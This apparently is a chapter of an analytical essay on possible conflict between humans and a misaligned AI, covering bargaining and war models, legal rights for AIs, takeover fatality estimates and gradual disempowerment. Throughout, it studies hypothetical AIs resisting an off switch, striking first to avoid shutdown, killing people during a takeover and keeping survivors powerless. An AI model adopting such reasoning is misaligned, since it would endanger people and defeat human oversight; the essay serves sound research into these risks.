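Suppose the AI believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, while humans believe they have a 50 percent chance. The AI will demand at least 70 and humans at least 40, which adds up to 110, so no split will satisfy both. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. Test scores are a poor guide to how an AI would do in a war, nobody has ever fought a war of this kind, and the two sides may interpret the same evidence differently. People who think of AIs as obedient tools may not realize there is anyone to bargain with. Each side also has a reason to bluff. The AI could try to prove its strength by revealing a weakness in the power grid, but humans would then fix it.

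Shifts in power can cause a war even if both sides agree about the odds. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing something worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The AI's chance of winning is 60 percent today, but humans expect it to reach 95 percent. War will then be worth 85 to the AI, so humans will be able to hold at most 15. Fighting now is worth 30 to them, so it looks better. The AI could offer them a generous share in the meantime, but 50 for one year and 15 for each of the next nine would average only 18.5. It could also promise to let them keep 30 forever, but they couldn't enforce the promise once it was stronger. Acemoglu and Robinson think nineteenth-century workers needed the vote because they had the same problem with promises of higher wages.

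Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, before Iraq could build a weapon. He expects AIs to gain power much faster than countries do, because developers keep adding computing power, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AIs can help improve other AIs. An AI that expected humans to attack before it became too powerful to stop might attack first.

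Some compromises would themselves shift power between humans and an AI. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AI in every later dispute, while allowing the AI to improve itself would weaken humans. A partial concession doesn't solve this, because allowing even a little self-improvement still shifts power a little.

A war between humans and an AI could be more destructive because the two sides lack shared limits. Human enemies often restrict the fighting by respecting conspicuous boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. These limits hold partly because each side can retaliate in kind if the other violates them. An AI might have no civilians for humans to spare in return, and its data centers might be in the middle of human cities. The war could therefore become total even if both sides would have preferred to limit it.

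Goldstein's remedies include measuring AIs' abilities better, capping how fast those abilities improve, and giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. The cap seems the most useful because it directly addresses the shift in power, but it would work only if every developer observed it.

Goldstein limits his argument to AIs that are roughly as powerful as humans. He thinks strategic models don't apply to a much stronger AI, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills. In the model, if the stakes were worth 100 and an AI was certain to win a war but would lose 1 by fighting, it would accept no less than 99. A peaceful deal would still be possible, but humans could keep at most 1, so avoiding war would do very little for them.

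### Would trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein describe the relation between humans and a moderately powerful AI as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs like these:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side attacks, it gets 1,000 instead of 0, and if the other side doesn't, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

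Humans and AIs could not avoid conflict by signing a contract not to fight, because whoever broke it and won would control any courts that survived. Giving AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, would not reliably help either. An AI will submit to humans only if it gets more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans will prefer exploiting it within the law to leaving it alone only if they get more than 3,000. The arrangement therefore works only if an exploited AI yields more than 4,000 in total. Humans would also have a constant motive to withdraw these protections, since every improvement for the AI would come at their expense, and the AI would know this.

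Salib and Goldstein propose instead to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property, and sue those who harm them, all of which corporations already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time and rely on a court to make the buyer provide it. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side and can be repeated indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won in a surprise attack.

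This depends heavily on how long trade is likely to last. Salib and Goldstein say that if the parties cared less about the future, they would generally just need more exchanges. But suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance after each exchange that trade will end for good. The expected total from trade is then 3/0.001, or 3,000, however patient the parties are, and a surprise attack is again worth more. Trade would have to be worth more than 5 per exchange for peace to be the better choice. An AI that expected to need humans less and less would see a considerable risk that trade would end.

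Even if trade is more valuable than a successful attack, the two sides could still go to war, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak, to show they intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence may not apply to an AI that merely calculates, because it would not come to sympathize with its trading partners, as Wright argues people may.

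Salib and Goldstein accept that the proposal would fail with an AI that could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself and do without their work. They think such an AI could be a long way off. A busy lawyer may hire an accountant even if she could do her own taxes faster, because her time is worth more in court, and an AI might hire humans for the same reason. This argument fails if keeping humans alive uses up resources the AI is short of.

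The rights might also help an AI to reach that point, since it could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without oversight, and would deny them privacy and the freedom to copy themselves. They also suggest that humans could keep a system ready to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that an AI would still have a lot to lose by attacking them. But the system would itself threaten the AI, which would therefore also have more to gain by getting rid of the people who controlled the system.

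*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) analyzes how humans would fare in bargaining with an AI that did not care about them. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and for humans this could be much less than they had before AI existed. Once the AI no longer depends on them at all, humans can stay as well off as before only if they can do it enough damage. If they need a tenth of all resources to live as well as they did, they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. If the damage they can do stays the same while the AI's potential output grows tenfold, a threat to destroy 20 percent of that output becomes a threat to destroy 2 percent.

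Legal rights for AIs may therefore be a good way to get through a period when neither side can easily defeat the other. They would not protect humans afterward unless the AI had come to care about humans by then. Medieval Jews had legal protection, but rulers who wanted their money often ignored it.

### Might a powerful AI leave humans alone?

Mohseni cites a more hopeful view from Matthew Barnett, who argues that an AI that no longer needed humans would also have less reason to harm them. Relations between species offer some support for this. Humans could probably wipe out many kinds of jellyfish if they made it a priority, but swimmers find it easier to avoid them. People protect honeybees, which can sting, because bees pollinate crops, and they ignore most other species. On this view, an AI powerful enough to exterminate humans would also be better at avoiding them, defending itself against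 them and finding uses for them, so we can't conclude from its power alone that it would choose extermination. A desperate enemy can also do a lot of damage, which would give the AI another reason to leave humans alone.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a powerful AI would attack just because it could. But we can't infer much about how an AI would treat humans from the number of species that humans leave alone, because jellyfish cannot switch us off or build something that could replace us. Humans have been much less tolerant of species that threaten them. The English hunted their wolves to extinction. Doctors could have kept controlling smallpox with vaccination and quarantine, but health workers eradicated the virus in the 1970s, and countries could then stop vaccinating. Even when people can live with a threat, getting rid of it once may take less effort than guarding against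 it forever, and Soares makes the same argument about how an AI would treat humans.

Avoidance would also work better against some dangers than others. An AI that moved its computers into space might be out of reach of anyone who wanted to switch it off. But it would leave behind people who could build a rival, and the rival could follow it. Whether it could safely ignore them would depend on its lead. If it was only a few months ahead, a new AI might catch up. If it had already spread to thousands of well-defended sites, a new AI would start so far behind that humans could perhaps build one without the first AI seeing it as a threat.

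Mutual benefit is most plausible early on, while an AI still needs people to run power stations and repair machines. But people also pose the greatest threat to it then, so its motive to strike first would be strongest just when it has the best reasons to keep the peace.

### After an AI has won

If an AI took over and no human could seriously threaten it, its fear should fade. In Saklakov's calculation, an AI that faces no risk of shutdown has nothing to gain by attacking. Under the luxury good hypothesis, this change would also favor moral inclusion, because danger from outsiders is one of the conditions that prevent it. An AI that had absorbed human group psychology might then begin to care about humans, whereas one that acted only on a calculation like Saklakov's would just stop fighting them.

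Any improvement in how an AI treated humans could come too late. The AI would be most afraid when it was weakest, before and during the takeover, and it might do things then that it could not undo. Human societies have sometimes come to regret what they did to an outgroup and treated the survivors or their descendants better, but if an AI killed everyone while it was still afraid, there would be no survivors to treat better.

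If humans survived, the AI's safety might depend on keeping them weak. It would have nothing to fear from people without laboratories, chip factories or armies, but if it gave these back, it would have reason to fear them again. Thomas Jefferson described slavery this way in 1820, writing that slaveholders had "the wolf by the ear" and could neither hold it nor safely let it go. The country was at peace, and slaveholders were among its richest people, but Jefferson was afraid of what enslaved people might do if freed.

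The luxury good hypothesis therefore needs a distinction between two kinds of safety. A group that is safe because nobody wants to harm it can extend rights to outsiders without endangering itself, but a group that is safe because it has made sure nobody can harm it would have to give up some of that safety. A dominant AI would be in the second position unless humans had stopped wanting to resist it.

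Salib and Goldstein's model contains the same problem with the roles reversed. When AIs have only basic protections, the stable outcome is that humans exploit them and the AIs obey, with payoffs of 3,500 for humans and 1,500 for the AIs. If humans became kinder and left the AIs alone, they would be less safe, because an AI could get 5,000 by attacking but only 3,000 by keeping the peace. After a takeover, the AI might likewise find that kindness to humans made it less safe, even if it had started to care about them.

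Humans would also find it hard to prove that they were harmless. A prisoner who behaves well under guard may be peaceful or waiting for a chance to escape. Developers have the same difficulty when an AI behaves well in a test. An AI that kept humans powerless would never see how they behaved with power, so its suspicion could last indefinitely.

History gives some reason to think this trap can be escaped. When Britain freed the slaves in its Caribbean colonies in the 1830s, the massacres that many planters had predicted did not happen. After the Second World War, the Allies restored self-government to West Germany and Japan within ten years and helped them become rich. Some military limits remained, as Japan's constitution renounced war and West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons. An AI could similarly let humans run their own cities and governments while forbidding them to build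 advanced AIs. It could also return power gradually and watch how they used it.

The Western Allies needed West Germany and Japan as partners against the Soviet Union, and Britain freed its slaves under pressure from a mass movement and a major revolt in Jamaica. An AI that needed nothing from humans and faced no pressure would have neither of these reasons to include humans morally. If several AIs shared power, one might want human allies, but that would give the others more reason to keep humans weak.

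A better reply is that a very powerful AI would have ample resources to guard humans. In the comments on Soares's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have less than a one in a billion chance that humans would seriously inconvenience it. A trillionth of humanity's resources today is about $100 a year. Another commenter argues that assigning several superintelligent AI police officers to each human would take few resources compared with keeping that human alive. If killing people and monitoring them both take almost no resources, even a slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough for the AI to do so, even if Soares is right that killing them is easier.

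This argument is strong for an AI that has been in power for some time and grown enormously, but much weaker for one that has only just taken power and may still depend on a few vulnerable data centers. Christiano himself thinks a weak AI might kill many people during a takeover because it could not otherwise be sure they were harmless. He also thinks AIs at war with one another might sacrifice humans for a small advantage.

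An AI could let humans live under guard without giving them freedom. People who each had a police officer guarding them might live comfortably, but they would have no power to change how the AI treated them. Better guarding could allow more freedom, though, because an AI that could reliably detect any attempt to build a rival would have little reason to restrict anything else people did.

Whether the AI would free humans depends on how much it cared about them and how much risk remained. Suppose that freeing them raised its chance of losing everything by one in a billion, and that it valued their freedom a millionth as much as everything it stood to lose. The gain would then be a thousand times the expected loss, so it should free them. But if free humans had a one in a thousand chance of building a rival that could defeat it, the expected loss would be a thousand times the gain, and it should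 keep them under guard. An AI that did not care about humans at all would have no reason to accept even the smaller risk.

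## What would follow if an AI wanted the resources humans depend on?

An AI that had nothing to fear from humans might still want the land, energy and materials that keep them alive. Winning a war would not remove this motive, because an AI whose goal is to do as much of something as possible can always use more resources.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to humans would do best to use every source that yields more energy than it takes to exploit, including plants, animals and people. A common hope is that it would mine asteroids instead, since Earth has so little of the solar system's energy, but Soares answers that it could do both. He recalls from an old calculation that burning all the living things on a square meter of Earth yields about ten times the energy that sunlight brings to that area in a day. That gain is small, but a faster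 start would let the AI's probes reach some distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

The AI could also kill everyone by surrounding the sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would block the sunlight and freeze Earth. Christiano, replying to Soares, thinks it more plausible that very fast industrial growth would wreck the climate first. Waste heat alone could do this. People use about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If AIs doubled the power used on Earth every year, within 13 years their machines would give off more heat than Earth absorbs from the sun, and crops would fail well before that. The AIs could cause this as a side effect of growth, without being hostile to humans.

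### How much would it cost to spare humans?

Christiano's main reply is that people should estimate how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. He guesses between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. In his view, the energy in living things hardly matters, and most of what an AI would lose by sparing humans would come from delay. He thinks keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. For an AI with plans for the next ten billion years, a month is about one part in 120 billion.

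If he is right, even very slight concern could save humans. Christiano points out that most human societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources on many things, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and thinks there are many ways it could come to care a little about the civilization that created it. But an AI that mildly disliked humans could get rid of them with just as few resources.

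In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt describes several ways an AI could spare people. The least demanding is to scan their brains and run the scans as software, which might use a trillionth of the AI's resources. The AI could also move people into shelters while it wrecked the planet outside. In the discussion below the post, Greenblatt estimates that this would delay the AI's expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. Leaving Earth intact and expanding in space instead might take up to three years longer, but would still probably use less than a billionth of the AI's resources.

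The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that anyone gives something up just because it is a tiny share of what they have. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, so an AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere to keep Earth warm would lose that fraction of the light it could collect. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares this with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse to give. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that you could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but almost certainly don't.

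The comparison with Arnault is weaker than it looks. Giving $77 to each of the world's roughly eight billion people would take more than $600 billion, so he has to refuse nearly everyone, however kind he is. Also, most people who would not give a stranger $77 would not starve him to get it, and an AI that blocked the sun would be doing something more like starving him. But this difference matters only if the AI distinguishes between refusing a gift and taking what someone needs to live. The stones are a better comparison for an AI that cares about humans as little as people care about having forty-one stones. Greenblatt agrees that everyone would die if an AI held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, but disagrees about how likely it is to have such a reason.

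### How likely are people to survive?

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50 percent of people would die in expectation, with about a 25 percent chance of human extinction. He calls these numbers guesses on a very speculative subject and describes his notes as low-effort. The table breaks down both estimates by cause. The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction.

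| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% of people die in expectation | 15% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die in expectation | 5% |
| An AI that wants to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

Together, these causes give roughly a 25 percent chance of extinction. In the other 75 percent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die on average, which adds about 26 points and brings the expected share of people killed to about half.

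Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion depends mostly on whether an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. He puts the chance of that at 85 percent, and the chance that such a motive would fail to save them at 20 percent. That leaves a 68 percent chance that the motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8). He then adjusts this upward, partly because he sees perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AI would care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on keeping them alive.

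Much of this motive would come from trade rather than concern for humans. Greenblatt guessed that 60 percent of it came from trade and 40 percent from the AI's own kindness. The AI might one day meet aliens who would give it something in return for having kept humans alive. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. If an AI kept humans alive only for such trades, it would be showing strategic tolerance, and any moral concern would be its trading partner's. Trading partners might also want something that humans would hate. One reader suggests that some aliens would prefer a stored copy of humanity to a living one.

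Other readers think Greenblatt is too optimistic about kindness. One commenter on the original notes gives no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care even a little. The commenter argues that developers would have to get a lot right to make an AI care about humans in a way they would welcome, and that if they had managed that, the AI probably would not have taken over. Soares likewise thinks that making a very capable AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it the right values.

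Greenblatt replies that humans give some weight to what other existing beings want, even though a mind could care about countless other things. A critic answers that humans are a single example, and that minds with a different origin will have different desires. This objection is weaker for language models, because they learn from human writing and pick up at least some human attitudes from it, as the experiments on group bias and human authorship suggest. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes a similar case, comparing the concern an AI might pick up in training with the reluctance humans would probably feel to let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out. But the experiments did not test whether such attitudes would survive as an AI became far more capable, and Soares doubts that they would.

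In the discussion, Greenblatt later raised his estimates to about a 35 percent chance that industrial expansion would kill most people and about a 25 percent chance that it would cause something like extinction. He thinks disagreements of this size should make little difference to what people do now, because a takeover would be terrible even if most people lived through it.

### When slight concern is not enough

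Suppose an AI would give up as much as a millionth of its resources to keep humans alive. If sparing them takes a billionth, that is only a thousandth of the most it would give up, so it spares them. Now suppose it is racing other AIs for unclaimed resources, and sparing humans would delay it by a month and lose it a hundredth of what it could otherwise expect to win. That loss is 10,000 times the most it would give up, so it does not spare them, even though it cares about humans as much as before and the AIs together have just as many resources.

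Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. The AIs could avoid this by all agreeing to pause for a month, so that none would fall behind the others. But an AI that did not care about humans would agree only if the others offered it something in return, and they would all have to trust one another to stop. An agreement might also leave humans out. One commenter on Soares's essay imagines AIs dividing up the universe and forgetting to include humans in the negotiations.

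An impatient AI could also lose a lot by sparing humans if doing so delayed its plans. If it values everything 5 percent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay loses it about 0.4 percent of the total value, which is four million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt points out that such an AI would be less likely to attempt a slow takeover and more willing to accept a deal, because it would care less about what it could gain in the distant future.

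The outcome also depends on whether the AI would ever have enough of what it wants most. One reader of Greenblatt's notes objects that someone who cares slightly about a thing doesn't necessarily spend a small share of their resources on it. Unless they get tired of peaches, a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents will buy only peaches rather than spend 1 percent of the grocery budget on apples.

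The same reader supposes that preserving Earth would require the AI to give up a billionth of everything it could reach, or one galaxy of perhaps a hundred billion stars. An AI that always set aside a millionth of its resources for humans would give up the galaxy, but one that valued humans as much as ten stars would take it. If the second AI could never leave the solar system, sparing Earth might require only a billionth of one star, and it would spare Earth too. Greater wealth would therefore make the second AI more dangerous to humans, much as the cotton boom made American planters richer and gave them more to lose by freeing their slaves.

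Greenblatt answers that he has the first kind of concern in mind. He thinks it is common in humans, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. The critic thinks it describes humans better than typical AIs trained by reward. Either way, to judge whether an AI could spare humans with little sacrifice, we would need to know more than its total wealth. We would also need to know whether it had rivals and how quickly its desire for more resources fell as it got richer.

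### Is plenty only temporary?

In *This is the Dream Time* (Overcoming Bias, 2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that wealth per person will eventually fall again. People have become richer only because total income has grown faster than population. If income doubled once a century, in a million years it would be 10³⁰⁰⁰ times as large, but our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. So economic growth must slow at some point, while population can keep catching up. People in rich countries have few children on average, but some groups, such as the Hutterites, have many, and in the long run such groups will outnumber everyone else. Unless strong central controls prevent it, Hanson expects most of our distant descendants to live near subsistence.

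Hanson also thinks good times explain much of our interest in charity and morals. Our ancestors had few possessions that would last until the next bad year, so in good years they invested in allies and reputation. By their standards, we live in very good times. This fits the luxury good hypothesis but suggests that inclusion may not last. If populations grow until nobody has anything to spare, groups that help outsiders will be at a disadvantage again, as Buchanan thinks they once were.

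AIs could use up their surplus much faster than people could, because they can copy themselves. If each AI started with a million times the resources it needs to keep running, and the number of AIs doubled every year while total resources stayed the same, they would have nothing to spare for humans after 20 years. Hanson expects people near subsistence to be basically happy, although he later admitted in *Dreamtime Drift* that he had not thought much about how painful returning to such conditions might be. But humans living among AIs that had only enough to keep running would be worse off than those people, because every bit of land or power the humans used could keep another AI running.

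This outcome depends on nobody being able to limit copying. Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, predicts a return to near-subsistence living only if no universe-wide government regulates strongly. A reader of the original essay similarly argued that whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction where it causes them problems. A single dominant AI could easily do this, so the concentration of power that left humans helpless could also preserve the abundance that made it easy to spare them.

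### Would humans be safer if they were useful?

Soares argues that people could not count on an AI keeping them alive to work for it, because a capable enough AI could use the same materials to make a better worker. The United States had more than 20 million horses in the 1910s and about 3 million in 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced them. Soares says the remaining horses exist because some people care about them and enjoy having them.

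*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not how much anyone gets paid. Even a worker who is worse at everything can gain from trade, as when a lawyer hires an accountant, but that worker may still earn too little to live on. Suppose a plot of land can feed one person or power machines that do the work of a thousand people. The landowner can charge the machines' owners almost a thousand people's wages in rent. Someone who earns one person's wage cannot afford to grow food there, even if there is still a job for them.

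Humans could lose the resources they depend on without an AI takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people largely because the institutions need them. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because their work is valuable. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. If AIs took over all this work, firms and governments would have much less reason to care what people wanted. Competition could push them to hand the work to AIs even if no AI sought power.

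Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but lose influence. If their income doubled while the whole economy grew a thousandfold, their share of it would fall from 100 percent to 0.2 percent. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. A family whose income rose from $50,000 to $60,000 could not afford its food, housing and power if their total price rose from $20,000 to $70,000. The government could give people a share of the income from AI, but they would then rely on a government that no longer needed them.

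The main evidence comes from rentier states, which live off oil or similar revenue, and it is mixed. These states are often less responsive to their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Qatar gives its citizens little say in government but provides them with generous benefits, though it hardly needs their work. The foreign workers who do most of the country's work have far fewer rights. How well a state treats people therefore doesn't always depend on how much it needs them. Rich countries also care for severely disabled people who will never work, which is hard to explain by usefulness alone. But all of these countries are run by humans, many of whom have disabled relatives or expect to need care themselves. An AI would have neither reason to look after people who could not work.

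Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would resist being drawn into this situation. Kulveit and colleagues describe one loss of influence leading to another, but Jedlička thinks they overlook forces that would counteract this. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as a rumor can cause a run on a sound bank. If they expected AI to make them powerless, they might organize against it long before it did, and the conflict could change how AI developed or who controlled it.

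This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. It is less reassuring about a later stage, because Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and automated forces to make protest much harder. To succeed, a movement would probably have to act while the government still needed human police and soldiers. At that point, many people might still be getting richer and see no reason to join.

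If people were no longer protected by being useful to an AI, they would have to rely on its concern for them. On his blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey responds to the economist Scott Sumner, who sees a trend for more intelligent agents to be more ethical. McCluskey accepts that cooperative agents will probably dominate the future but is less sure that they will cooperate with humans. He compares how humans treat cats and chickens. His impression is that greater human intelligence has not improved how people treat these animals, while greater wealth has helped a little. He says people mostly know what factory farms are like, but cost seems to influence them more than ethics does.

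Chickens fare worse than cats because they are useful, and an AI that had no use for human bodies or labor would at least have no reason to farm people. But people don't keep most useless animals as pets. They clear forests without finding out which beetles live there, and an AI might treat humans the same way if it neither had a use for them nor loved them. A reader of McCluskey's post adds that people recognize animals as fellow creatures with a similar history, and grow up on stories about animals that act like people. An AI might not feel that kinship with humans.

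### What would survivors have?

Even if an AI spared humans, it might not preserve them as they are. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but expects it to build its own improved version of them. People who wanted to preserve a wilderness might similarly decide to change its animals so that they no longer suffered. If an AI treated humanity this way, Soares says, the result would be a facsimile of humanity.

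Greenblatt counts people as dead if the AI changes them into very different people without their informed consent, or if it uploads them and they would object to that on reflection. But someone who lives out their life in a shelter counts as a survivor in his estimates, even if the oceans have boiled. One reader thinks many people would rather die than become software in an alien zoo, especially religious people who believe their souls will live on.

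An AI could keep humans alive without including them morally. A zoo may keep a tiger alive only for its visitors or for research, and an AI might likewise keep a few thousand humans as specimens. If it kept them alive for their own sake, it would include them to some degree, but it might still ignore most of what they wanted. Respect for their boundaries would do more for them. A commenter on Soares's essay suggests that an AI that learned from human culture might respect the boundaries of any being that was already there, and so leave humans alone even if it wasn't particularly fond of them.

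Letting humans govern themselves could take much more of the AI's resources than keeping them alive, because they might expand. Greenblatt thinks that giving humans even an entire star would, in the long run, use far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the resources in all the galaxies a patient AI could reach. But suppose humans started with a billionth of all resources and their use grew by 1 percent a year. If the total stayed the same, they would need all of it after about 2,100 years. The AI would therefore have to limit their numbers or their use of resources, so they would not be free to decide these things for themselves.

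Letting humans share in decisions about everything else would also take a lot of resources away from the AI's own goals. Before the takeover, humans controlled nearly all the resources anyone had put to use. If the AI gave them back control over 1 percent of its resources, and they used that share for their own purposes, the AI would give up ten million times as much as it would by using a billionth to keep them alive. An AI willing to give up at most a millionth of its resources for humans would save their lives but refuse to share power on these terms.

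The same AI could still let people govern a territory of fixed size, and with its technology they might live there far better than anyone does now. But they would have no power to keep the territory. If a rival AI appeared and the first one suddenly needed every resource it could get, it could take the territory back.
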